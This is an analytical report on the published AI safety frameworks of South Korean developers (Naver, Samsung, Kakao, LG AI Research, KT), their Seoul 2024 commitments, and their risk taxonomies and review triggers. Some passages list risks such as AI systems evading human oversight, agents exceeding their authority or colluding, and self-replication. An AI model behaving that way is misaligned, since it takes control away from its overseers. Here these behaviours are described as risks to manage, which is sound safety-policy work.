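# Safety Frameworks of South Korean AI Developers: Naver, Samsung, Kakao and LG

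## What the companies signed and what they published

A few South Korean companies train their own large AI models. Naver runs the country's best-known search portal and Kakao its main messaging app. Samsung Electronics makes phones, appliances and chips, LG AI Research is the LG group's AI laboratory, and SK Telecom and KT are telecommunications carriers. Since 2024, most of these companies have published documents on how they find, test and manage the risks of their AI systems. The documents developed alongside two sets of promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The two sets are easy to confuse because they were signed a day apart and several companies signed both, but their obligations differ considerably.

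A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits the risks of its AI models. The company writes the policy itself and can change it. In the most complete frameworks, the company names the dangers it is worried about, tests its models for them, sets in advance a result it would not accept, and commits to a response if a model reaches that result. Many documents called safety frameworks contain only some of these parts.

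### Basic terms

"Frontier AI" is a loose name for the most capable AI of the day. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Frontier Commitments) define it as general-purpose AI that handles many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (archive copy in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). This definition is relative, so a model that qualified in 2024 can stop qualifying as the best models improve, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

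A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Most of the policies it covers contain such thresholds, and developers use test results to see whether a model has crossed one. The Frontier Commitments also allow other kinds of threshold. A company may define its limit by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone can check whether a model has passed it.

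Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Engineers commonly estimate the total as

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the words, or pieces of words, in its training text. A model with 3 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than five hundred times below 10^26 FLOP, the line above which South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on developers. Compute is only a rough measure of scale. Better data or better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

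Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave, for instance by recasting a question it has refused as a scene in a novel. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall those copies or see how people use them, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model kept on the company's own servers.

### The Frontier Commitments

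On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add further organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to 20. Naver and Samsung Electronics are the only Korean signatories among the 20, which include neither Kakao nor LG AI Research.

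The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Eight numbered commitments describe the approach that the framework should set out. In plain words, each company undertakes to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It should also consider the results of outside evaluators, again as appropriate.
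2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it arrived at them, give examples, and monitor how close its models come.
3. Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for model weights that it has not released.
4. Lay down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
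5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and keep checking whether its safeguards are adequate.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources inside the company, and review its internal governance continuously.
7. Make public how it carries out these commitments, except where disclosure would raise the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as its home government, as appropriate.
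8. Explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The second and fourth commitments matter most because a threshold with a stated consequence binds a company, in reputation if not in law, to act against its commercial interest when a test comes out badly. A company can satisfy several of the others by describing what it already does. The UK government stressed the same point when it presented the agreement, saying that leading companies had committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

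The text still leaves the companies considerable discretion. The commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and many of the duties that involve outsiders apply only "as appropriate". Signatories may also change their approach later if they publicly explain what changed and why.

It is harder to say how far the commitments apply to the Korean companies. The signatories specified that every reference to a model or system means a frontier model or system. On a literal reading, the eight commitments cover few or none of the models of a company that trails the best in the world, and such a company could argue that it has nothing to write a framework about. But the promise to publish applies to every organisation on the list, with no exemption for those that lag behind. METR appears to take this broader view, since it tracks every signatory that has yet to publish, regardless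 of how strong its models are.

### The Business Pledge

On 22 May 2024, at a side event of the same summit, 14 companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge (the Business Pledge). *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), in "The World and Japan" Database, lists all six Korean companies: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The other eight were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cisco joined on 13 August 2024. Eight of the original 14, including Naver and Samsung, had signed the Frontier Commitments the day before. Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed only the Business Pledge.

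The Business Pledge covers much more than severe risk. Under the headings of safety, innovation and inclusivity, the companies promise to keep investing in advanced models, work with small firms and start-ups, train specialists, and offer services that help socially vulnerable groups. The passage closest to a safety framework commits them to "robust internal governance and risk management policies". Through these policies, they are to find and evaluate vulnerabilities, use the results of internal evaluations when developing their models, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They are also to consider external evaluations where appropriate, for example by a national AI safety institute.

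The Business Pledge contains no thresholds, no deadline, and no commitment to withhold a dangerous model. It also does not commit companies to publishing a framework, so a company could keep its entire risk policy internal and still comply.

The wording of the Business Pledge probably explains part of the confusion over who signed what. In it, the companies "recognize" the Frontier Commitments, along with a United Nations resolution and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and undertake to work towards responsible development in line with all three. Kakao and LG AI Research have thus endorsed the Frontier Commitments in general terms without accepting the specific duties. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* linked the two documents more closely, describing the pledge as aligned with the previous day's commitments.

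The South Korean government followed up on the Business Pledge. At a Ministry of Science and ICT conference on 26 November 2024, all six Korean signatories described their risk management plans, technical research and internal governance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. The companies were publicly reporting on their own progress, and the article does not mention an independent check.

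### The models behind the documents

Naver's main model is HyperCLOVA X, a large language model built around the Korean language. Naver promotes it as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that reflects a particular country's language and circumstances. By 2026 Naver described its services as combinations of internal and external models, large and small. One such service is AI Tab, a conversational search tool that recommends products and places and takes users on to a purchase or booking. *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개* (박) reports that AI Tab passed four million users about two months after its beta launch in April 2026.

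Kakao's models are called Kanana. On 28 July 2026 the company released two small ones, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. In *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*, 정 quotes Kakao's head of AI safety describing them as open-source. Kakao compared them with models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. Models of this size are far from the frontier on any reading of the definition.

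Samsung has a family of generative models named Gauss. Samsung states in a summary dated 1 January 2026 that its training data includes data bought or licensed from third parties, some of which may contain personal information. LG AI Research develops EXAONE, SK Telecom develops A.X, and KT develops Mi:dm. All three companies have released open-weight versions of their models.

In August 2026, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao submitted competing applications to provide free AI services to the whole population using domestically developed models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*. LG affiliates joined Kakao's consortium, while Naver Cloud did not take part. The government planned a beta service for the end of September and a full launch in December. The service would give a very large number of people access to models that are modest by world standards.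 The Frontier Commitments focus on the most capable models and were not written to address the risk of deploying weaker models so widely.

### The documents in order of date

Naver moved first, announcing its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, mistakenly places the launch at the Seoul summit itself, but NAVER's press release is dated 17 June.

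The cover of the edition that Naver now distributes, NAVER (2024), gives 17 June 2024 as the date of first publication but lists the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up only in March 2026, as the document's manager. Naver has evidently reissued the document, but the passages on risk and assessment match the English web version of 7 August 2024, NAVER (2024), almost word for word. They can therefore be used as evidence of what the company committed to in 2024.

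Kakao followed on 23 October 2024, presenting the Kakao AI Safety Initiative at its annual developer event. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* describes guidelines made up of ethical principles, a repeating risk management cycle and a decision-making structure. The principles build on guidelines that the Kakao group issued in March 2023, more than a year before the summit, so the initiative partly reorganised existing policy.

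Samsung's AI Safety Framework is undated. Samsung connects the framework's announcement with the Paris summit of February 2025 on its ethics page, *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*. It last updated that page on 26 June 2026, and the page still pointed to the framework with no mention of a newer edition.

| Date | Company | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework, now "ASF Beta" | Framework for frontier models |
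| 23 October 2024 | Kakao | Kakao AI Safety Initiative | Company-wide guidelines |
| February 2025 | Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | Framework for on-device AI |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver | AI Safety Framework 2.0 | Framework for AI services |
| 18 August 2026 | Kakao | Safety results for two Kanana-2 models | Test results |
| 16 September 2026 | Naver | AI Safety Progress Report | Report on practice |

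LG AI Research publishes accountability reports on AI ethics and has drawn up the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT), a list of 226 risk categories. KT has published a Responsible AI report. Such reports mostly describe what a company has done, whereas in a framework the company states what it will do in a given situation, and only a statement about future conduct can later be broken. SK Telecom took part in the ministry's November 2024 conference with the other signatories of the Business Pledge.

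NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) made the largest change in the series. The company presented it at a forum in Seoul the day after publishing it. Naver gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had built AI into many of its services, and the same model can carry different risks in different services. Second, those services had begun using several models at once, whereas in 2024 they typically relied on one. Third, the AI Basic Act had come into force on 22 January 2026. The Frontier Commitments require signatories to explain changes to their approach, and Naver does so here, although it doesn't mention the commitments in either of its frameworks.

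Naver's September 2026 progress report gives examples of the new framework applied in actual services, according to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정). Kakao seems to be taking a similar approach. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) reports that both companies are extending their safety management from models to services and to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

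### How Samsung's document is classed

Samsung signed both the Business Pledge and the Frontier Commitments, so its framework could in principle be a response to either, but the company connects it only with the pledge. Samsung says on its ethics page that it joined the Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled its commitments under that pledge, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". The page does not mention the Frontier Commitments.

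The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, contained twelve company policies, including Naver's. Under a separate heading for other companies, METR listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It noted that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and it listed Samsung beside IBM, noting that Samsung had published an on-device AI safety framework. These entries account for all 20 signatories.

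Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* supports METR's assessment. The five-page document covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance within the limits of its memory and power supply. Samsung describes how it checks its data, how it tests models against public benchmarks for faults such as toxicity and bias, and how its red team works. It does not define an intolerable level of risk. If a test exposes a weakness, the development team considers remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and a second assessment follows. The framework does not cover the case in which no remedy works, the subject of the fourth Frontier Commitment.

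Samsung's document addresses the Business Pledge fairly well. It covers the search for vulnerabilities and the return of test results to developers, but has little on how Samsung would handle a safety incident after release. It leaves out the central part of the Frontier Commitments, the thresholds for frontier models. Samsung could argue that it has no frontier models and so needs no thresholds, which would be reasonable on a literal reading of the commitments, but it does not make this argument on its ethics page or in the framework.

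Naver may no longer belong among the twelve. METR's December 2025 index counted Naver's 2024 policy, which explicitly addressed frontier models, but Naver rewrote that policy in 2026.

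## Which risks the documents cover

The policies METR compares all cover severe risks, so whether a Korean document is comparable depends first on which harms it lists. These harms fall into two broad kinds. Catastrophic harm is damage on the scale of a whole society, such as an attack with a biological weapon, the sabotage of a power grid, or an AI system that nobody can stop. Everyday harm comes from the ordinary use of a service, such as a biased recommendation, a leaked phone number, or bad advice that costs someone money. Everyday harm can still be fatal, as when a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, but a single failure hurts far fewer people.

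### Naver's two risks of 2024

Naver's 2024 framework is mainly about catastrophic harm. It names two risks, loss of control and misuse, and gives each its own assessment method.

In the English edition, NAVER defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". In the plainer Korean edition, NAVER describes a grave future risk that people will no longer be able to influence AI systems, and excludes automation with existing AI from the definition. Replacing a call centre with a chatbot would therefore not count as loss of control.

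Only an extreme event would meet this definition. An AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop, or that opens an account it had no permission to use, has escaped someone's control but hasn't disempowered humanity. On a strict reading, Naver would have nothing to record until humanity had already been disempowered. In the English edition, Naver softens this by promising to look for "signs of alarm", but it doesn't describe any.

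In the Korean edition, Naver is also more doubtful about the risk. It writes that loss of control does not rise steadily as AI performance improves, but that some people believe it could arise in very advanced systems, and that the company will keep watch because of this public concern. In the English edition, Naver says simply that it takes the risk seriously. The Korean edition therefore presents loss of control largely as a concern held by others, although both editions commit Naver to the same checks.

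The editions differ more substantially on misuse. The English edition's example is the development of "hazardous biochemical weapons". The Korean edition's example is the development of biochemical substances, which includes lawful work such as drug research, so the same ability can help or harm. Naver's English press release of June 2024 follows the Korean wording and gives biochemical material development as an example of a specialised use that Naver would open only to qualified users.

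Naver also states in Korean that misuse can occur however advanced or simple the AI system is, but most of the policies that METR compares treat danger as depending on a model's capabilities. Naver's view fits fraud and harassment, since even a weak model can help with them. It fits biological weapons less well, because a model has to be quite capable to make a difference to someone trying to build one.

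Neither definition mentions cyberattacks, which appear only in Naver's account of a public red-teaming event in April 2024. Participants tested language models for seven kinds of fault, including cyberattacks, disinformation, bias and illegal content. Naver also acknowledges public debate about the technical limitations of current AI, but does not count these limitations as a third risk. The 2024 document therefore covers everyday harm mostly as background.

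### Naver's nine combinations of 2026

Naver's framework (NAVER, 2026) first names three groups to protect: users, members of society, and the AI service ecosystem. It then names three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Pairing each group with each value gives nine combinations, which Naver calls its AI Risk Taxonomy. Teams use the taxonomy as a starting point when deciding which risks to review in a particular service.

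Naver gives no examples for the nine combinations. One would be a shopping agent that steers a customer to a fraudulent seller, which threatens a user's economic value. Another would be a search answer that repeats a slur about migrants, which discriminates against members of society, including people who have never used the service.

The grid also has a cell for the life and physical safety of the AI service ecosystem, but it is unclear what belongs there. Naver does not define the ecosystem, which might include sellers, publishers, outside developers or all of them, and its explanation of life and physical safety mentions only users and the public. Naver seems to have included the cell for symmetry.

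A more detailed list followed in September 2026. According to 정, Naver's progress report introduces N-ARTI, which classifies the risks of AI services into 110 items. Naver designed it to account for differences between services while keeping one standard across the company. 정 does not list the items, so it is unclear from the article whether any of them concern weapons or loss of control.

Between 2024 and 2026, Naver's focus moved from catastrophic to everyday harm. Naver writes that the new taxonomy refines the misuse risks of 2024 into risks that may arise within AI services. The company does not mention biochemical weapons or loss of control, and it does not explain why it dropped loss of control, which was half of the old framework.

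Omitting loss of control is more serious than omitting weapons. The 2026 framework covers weapons in principle, since using a Naver service to plan a mass poisoning would still come under the life and physical safety of members of society, although nothing in the grid prompts a team to think of weapons. Loss of control has no obvious place in the grid, because the only harms listed are injury, financial loss and discrimination, and a system that evades its operators may not yet have caused any of them.

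Two of Naver's three reasons for the rewrite, the spread of AI through its services and the use of several models at once, are good grounds for looking at more than the model itself. The same answer from the same model may be harmless in a weather service but dangerous in a health service. When a service passes a request through several models, a fault can also arise from how they interact, and testing each model alone would miss it.

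These arguments support adding service risks to the list, but they give no reason to remove loss of control. Lee quotes Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, as saying that the challenge has "expanded beyond simply making a single model safe", which implies that making individual models safe is still part of it.

The 2026 framework comes closest to discussing control in its closing pages, where Naver describes AI services that reason and act for themselves within limits set by the user, such as its own AI Shopping Agent. Naver promises to examine risks that need a new definition as such services spread. A shopping agent that spent more than its owner allowed would not threaten humanity, but it would be a small, practical case of the problem Naver defined in the most extreme terms two years earlier.

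### Is the 2024 framework still in force?

Naver has not said whether the 2026 framework replaces the 2024 one. If it does, Naver is no longer committed to regular checks for loss of control, because only the 2024 text makes that commitment.

Some evidence suggests that the older document still has a role. Naver still had it on its website in August 2026, without marking it as withdrawn, and the English web version was still online in July. Naver also reissued the document under the AI Safety Center's name, which it would be unlikely to do with an abandoned policy. The 2026 framework does not explicitly repeal its predecessor.

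Other evidence also suggests that the new framework has replaced the 2024 one. Naver now calls the 2024 text "Beta" and the new one "2.0", as software companies do when one version replaces another. Lee describes the new framework as an updated version of the old, and 박 describes it as an overhaul of the existing system. In 2024, Naver gave the working-level discussion of risks to the Future AI Center. That body is not part of the structure Naver set out in 2026, so the company can hardly be running the old framework exactly as written.

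A third possibility is that Naver considers the old framework part of the new one, so nothing has lapsed. In the September article, 정 describes ASF 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of AI models as well as the protection of users and services. That description is difficult to reconcile with the 2026 text, which has no procedure for judging a model's risk level apart from the service that uses it.

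The 2026 framework probably governs Naver's current work, with the 2024 framework remaining as a record of its earlier position. Outsiders cannot safely assume that Naver still checks for loss of control. Naver could clarify this with a short statement on its website.

### LG's 226 categories

LG AI Research has by far the longest published list of risks. The appendix to its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) gives a one-line description of each of the 226 categories in K-AUT, which fall into four domains.

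| Domain | Categories | Main basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Universal Declaration of Human Rights and related covenants | Encouragement of suicide, mass surveillance, biological weapons |
| Social safety | 75 | Academic studies, international guidelines, national laws | Disinformation, fraud, nuclear and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | South Korea's constitution and statutes, established historical scholarship | Regional prejudice, threats to North Korean defectors, denial of colonial-era abuses |
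| Future risk | 36 | Risk research by international bodies, technology forecasts | Colluding agents, evasion of human oversight, self-replication |

K-AUT is a tool for judging a model's answers. LG wrote five criteria for each category, and an answer that violates any one of them counts as inappropriate. This is why most entries in the list describe a risk of AI "being used to" do something harmful. The list is in effect a detailed description of what LG's EXAONE models should refuse to say or help with.

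LG's list includes catastrophic harm. It has separate entries for the development of biological weapons and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and others for explosives and toxic substances, the planning of terrorist attacks, and weapons made with 3D printers. A group of five entries covers cyberattacks: malicious code, intrusion into computer systems, attacks that overload a service with traffic, attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, and attacks on AI systems themselves. LG is more specific about both weapons and cyberattacks than Naver was in either of its frameworks.

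LG gives "loss of AI control" as an example of future risk, but no entry in the appendix has that name. Instead, several entries cover parts of it, including AI systems that evade human oversight, agents that exceed their authority, agents that collude with one another, and systems that extend their own capabilities or persistence without permission. These entries are more useful than Naver's 2024 definition because a tester could observe each behaviour well before any catastrophe. But they fit awkwardly into a scheme for judging answers, since a model may answer every question about human oversight perfectly and still evade oversight when working as an agent.

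LG's K-AUT classifies risks well, but it sets no limits. It does not attach a capability threshold to any category or rank the categories by severity. The same rule applies to help with a nuclear weapon and help with breaking traffic laws, which are separate categories.

The count of 226 is also one too high, because the Korean domain lists biased political expression twice with the same description. The error is harmless, but it suggests that LG assembled the list in groups of five and ten and needed to fill the places.

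LG uses a separate list from K-AUT to review individual projects, which covers risks from data, models and systems and risks to the people affected. In 2025, LG reviewed about 60 projects and recorded 219 potential risks, of which 60 per cent concerned data. Unrepresentative data was the most common problem, and copyright was among the next most common. LG's taxonomy also includes weapons and runaway agents, but most of the risks its project teams find are routine ones like these data problems.

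### Kakao, Samsung and KT

Kakao divides risks by their cause. Its *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* classifies risks generated by AI as technical and risks generated by humans as ethical. Kakao says that defining the two separately helps it assess each suitably and set priorities. The division looks a little like Naver's of 2024, in which loss of control came from the AI system and misuse came from people. However, Kakao does not define its categories in catastrophic terms, as Naver did.

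Many cases have both human and technical causes. If a model rejects job applicants from one region because its training data contained prejudice against them, the AI produced the decision, but people wrote the data and others chose to use it. If a user tricks a model into giving instructions for a crime, the case involves both the user's intent and a technical failure to refuse. Kakao does not explain how it classifies such cases, which could matter because the category determines how the company assesses the risk.

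Specific harms appear in Kakao's ten ethical principles, which cover discrimination, privacy, security, the exclusion of older or disabled users, and respect for human rights. One principle concerns people who become too dependent on AI, or who use it in ways that weaken their autonomy or threaten their physical or mental safety. Another states that AI may have social consequences its designers did not intend. The principles do not mention weapons or loss of control, although the one on security includes malicious use and abnormal operation.

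Kakao has since turned to agents. At its developer conference on 13 October 2026, the company's AI safety leader said it would build a system to detect, evaluate and respond to AI risks, and would soon add technical detection measures to its services, according to *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도* (박서린, 2026). Agents will make it harder to divide risks by cause, because an agent acts on a person's instructions but chooses many of the steps itself.

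Samsung has the shortest list. It says it measures its models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and it adds user privacy and malicious attacks as concerns for AI that runs on a device. All of these are everyday harms. The attacks it describes are on Samsung's own AI, such as attempts to get past its defences, while frontier frameworks are more concerned with attackers who use a model against somebody else.

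Samsung's list is somewhat open-ended, because its evaluators identify each model's possible risks before they design the tests. They could include help with weapons, but the framework doesn't instruct them to. This omission is much easier to defend for a small model that summarises messages on a phone than for a large general-purpose system.

KT's taxonomy falls between Samsung's and LG's in length. The *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), from KT's Responsible AI Center, sorts risks into eleven categories under three headings. Content safety covers violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. The socio-economic heading covers political and religious neutrality, advice in specialised fields that could sway a user's decisions, and "anthropomorphism", meaning claims by an AI system that it has feelings, consciousness or rights. The legal heading covers privacy, copyright,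 illegal or unethical conduct, and weaponization.

Catastrophic harm falls under Weaponization, a single category that includes firearms, cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure and CBRN weapons. Unlike LG, KT can mark one answer as worse than another, using a severity scale from 0 (safe) to 3. But the scale grades answers within a category, so a detailed guide to making a pistol might receive the same top score as one for making nerve gas.

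KT's review of other companies' work notes that OpenAI deals with catastrophic risks separately in its Preparedness Framework, and concludes that a taxonomy should take account of severity. But KT did not create a separate tier for catastrophic risks. It placed weaponization under the legal heading, with privacy and copyright, and it has no category for loss of control.

Sorted by the kind of harm they cover, the six lists look like this:

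| List | Catastrophic harm | Everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 | Loss of control; misuse, with biochemical weapons as the English example | Mentioned only in passing |
| Naver, 2026 | Not named; weapons could come under life and physical safety | Physical harm, economic loss, discrimination |
| LG AI Research | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of oversight, self-replication | The great majority of its categories |
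| KT | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, within one category | Ten other categories |
| Kakao | Not named | Discrimination, privacy, dependence on AI and others |
| Samsung | Not named | Toxicity, bias, untruthfulness, privacy, attacks on the device |

Only LG and KT explicitly cover both kinds of risk, and neither signed the Frontier Commitments. The two Korean signatories, Naver and Samsung, now list no catastrophic risks, unless Naver's 2024 framework is still in force.

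### The case for country-specific risks

Several of these companies hold that AI safety depends partly on where people use the AI. In May 2024, Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, called for many different models that understand the context of each region, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June... Diverse Models Must Emerge"*. He said children could form a proper sense of history if they had a variety of models to learn from. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said the following month that cultural and geopolitical context affects a model's safety as well as its performance.

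LG has developed the idea furthest. It argues that international standards provide a sound foundation but may miss the culture, law and history of non-Western societies. Some of its 60 Korean categories concern history, such as denial of forced labour under Japanese colonial rule or of the wartime system of sexual slavery. Others concern North Korea, or domestic tensions such as prejudice between the Yeongnam and Honam regions, discrimination based on where someone studied, and the exploitation of pupils' stress over exams.

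Some of these are more than matters of etiquette. One category is the disclosure of North Korean defectors' personal information, which LG notes can threaten their safety. Another is false information about North Korean military provocations, which could cause alarm if it were convincing. The list also includes leaks of resident registration numbers, the identity numbers issued to South Koreans. A developer outside South Korea might have general rules on privacy and disinformation and still not recognise these cases.

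Models need safety testing in Korean as well as English. KT observes that public benchmarks for responsible AI tend to be narrow or heavily focused on English, so a model can do well on them without being tested in Korean. Attackers also exploit this gap by switching languages to get past safety filters, and LG has a category for such attacks. The need for Korean testing applies equally to catastrophic harm, since a model that refuses to discuss a nerve agent in English needs to refuse in Korean too.

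LG reports that global models did worse in its Korean and future-risk domains than in the other two. This supports the argument that safety depends on local knowledge, but LG wrote both the categories and the test, and used weaknesses found by its red teams to train its own model. Naver and LG also have a commercial interest in the argument, because it gives governments another reason to buy models built for their own countries. Naver announced its 2024 framework together with plans to develop such models abroad. LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit* explains that LG designed the Korean domain so that other countries can replace it with their own. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but independent test results would make it stronger.

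Someone also has to decide what the local view is, which is a harder problem. LG has two categories for extreme criticism of South Korea's alliance with the United States, one for belittling it and one for presenting its immediate end as the only solution. LG has no specific category for uncritical praise of the alliance, although its general category on political bias could cover that.

The categories on territory are also difficult to apply together. One forbids denying the sovereignty that a country exercises through historical rights and effective control. Another forbids presenting only one party's claim to a disputed territory as legitimate. The islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, which South Korea controls and Japan claims, seem to fall under both. LG has tried to be fair, and most of these entries target one-sidedness rather than any particular opinion, but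 a company that writes rules about national sensitivities will sometimes take a political position.

The main objection from the standpoint of the Frontier Commitments is that country-specific risks may take limited testing time away from severe ones. A long list can also look thorough even if very little of it concerns the worst outcomes. Even counting every entry on cyberattack, terrorism and disobedient agents, only about 15 of LG's 226 categories (7 per cent) could involve catastrophic harm, while 27 per cent fall under Korean sensitivity.

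LG's own benchmark has 2,260 questions, ten for each of 226 categories. The Korean domain has 600 questions, while biological weapons and CBRN weapons have 20 between them. If every question counts equally, a model could fail all 20 and lose less than one percentage point of its total score. Scoring the four domains separately would not help much, because only 10 of the 750 social safety questions are about CBRN weapons.

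Across the companies, however, there is little sign that Korean risk categories displace catastrophic ones. LG has the most Korean categories and also the most detailed coverage of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Samsung and Kakao list neither uniquely Korean risks nor catastrophic ones. Naver dropped its catastrophic risks in 2026 but replaced them with physical, economic and discriminatory harms that could occur in any country. The objection applies to how LG weights its categories, not to its inclusion of Korean ones. LG could answer it without deleting any categories by publishing a separate score for the few where a single failure could be disastrous.

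## What triggers a risk assessment

Naver's 2024 framework is the only one of these Korean documents that gives numerical criteria for when a company should assess its models for risk. These criteria are part of Naver's AI Risk Assessment Scale, which covers loss of control. For misuse, Naver used a separate matrix and tied the assessment mainly to deployment.

### Naver's 2024 scale

To use the scale, Naver first assigns a system to one of three levels of technology. The level determines how often Naver reviews the system.

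| Level | Naver's description | Review cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Hyperscale AI systems | None |
| Frontier AI | The most capable systems that exist now or will arrive in the next few years | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Future AI | Systems that have yet to arrive | To be decided once their capabilities are clearer |

Naver doesn't define hyperscale AI, a common South Korean term for very large models. It writes that large language models in general should have periodic reviews. That would include hyperscale models, but the table gives no review cycle for them.

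For frontier systems, Naver then has to judge whether performance has risen sixfold, presumably since the last review. It suggests using training compute as an indicator, because larger systems usually perform better. Test scores need some substitute because a model that already answers half of a test's questions correctly cannot raise its score sixfold.

Despite its name, the scale describes levels of technology rather than risk, and no review result would change a system's level. Naver says it uses the scale to examine whether the risk of losing control rises as AI advances, which is closer to a research question than a safety check.

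### Does HyperCLOVA X count as frontier AI?

Only frontier systems get reviews. Naver defines these by reference to the highest capabilities available, but doesn't specify whether that means in the world or within the company. A Naver model would have to rank among the best anywhere to qualify under the first reading, while Naver's best model would always qualify under the second, however far it trailed foreign competitors.

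In a blog post of 19 August 2024, NAVER (2024) calls HyperCLOVA X both a frontier AI model and the third hyperscale generative model in the world. The two labels are compatible in ordinary language, since a model can be both very large and among the best. On the scale, however, only the frontier label triggers a review, which is due every three months.

The blog post may have used "frontier" loosely, since it describes frontier models as general-purpose large language models, a definition that would include even Kakao's 1.3-billion-parameter model. But in 2026 NAVER again described the 2024 framework as its way of managing the risks of frontier AI models, which suggests it thinks it has such models.

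Naver chose the "frontier" label for HyperCLOVA X, so it is fair to hold the company to the quarterly reviews that go with it. Eight would have been due between 17 June 2024 and the publication of the new framework on 7 July 2026, although Naver did not promise to publish the reviews. A fixed threshold, such as the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the AI Basic Act, would have avoided the argument over who is at the frontier.

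### Three months or sixfold

The two parts of Naver's rule are badly matched. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to grow sixfold is

months to sixfold growth = 12 × ln 6 / ln *g*.

The sixfold rule would trigger an assessment before the three-month rule only if compute grew more than sixfold within three months, which is a rate of more than 1,296-fold a year. At fivefold growth a year, a rough figure for the leading models of recent years, sixfold growth takes about 13 months, and the three-month rule would already have required four assessments by then. Even at tenfold growth a year, it would take more than nine months.

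This calculation assumes smooth growth, but a company's training compute rises in jumps, when it finishes a new model. Suppose Naver completed a quarterly review and a week later introduced a model trained with eight times as much compute. The sixfold rule would then require a review immediately, about twelve weeks early. The rule is a useful precaution against sudden jumps, but it can never bring a review forward by more than three months.

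The calendar rule triggers most assessments. It also covers capability gains that add little training compute, such as those from better fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or from connecting an existing model to new tools. A calendar also suits Naver's view, stated in the Korean edition, that the risk of losing control does not rise steadily with performance. If that is right, a performance trigger alone could miss that risk.

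### Google DeepMind's use of the same numbers

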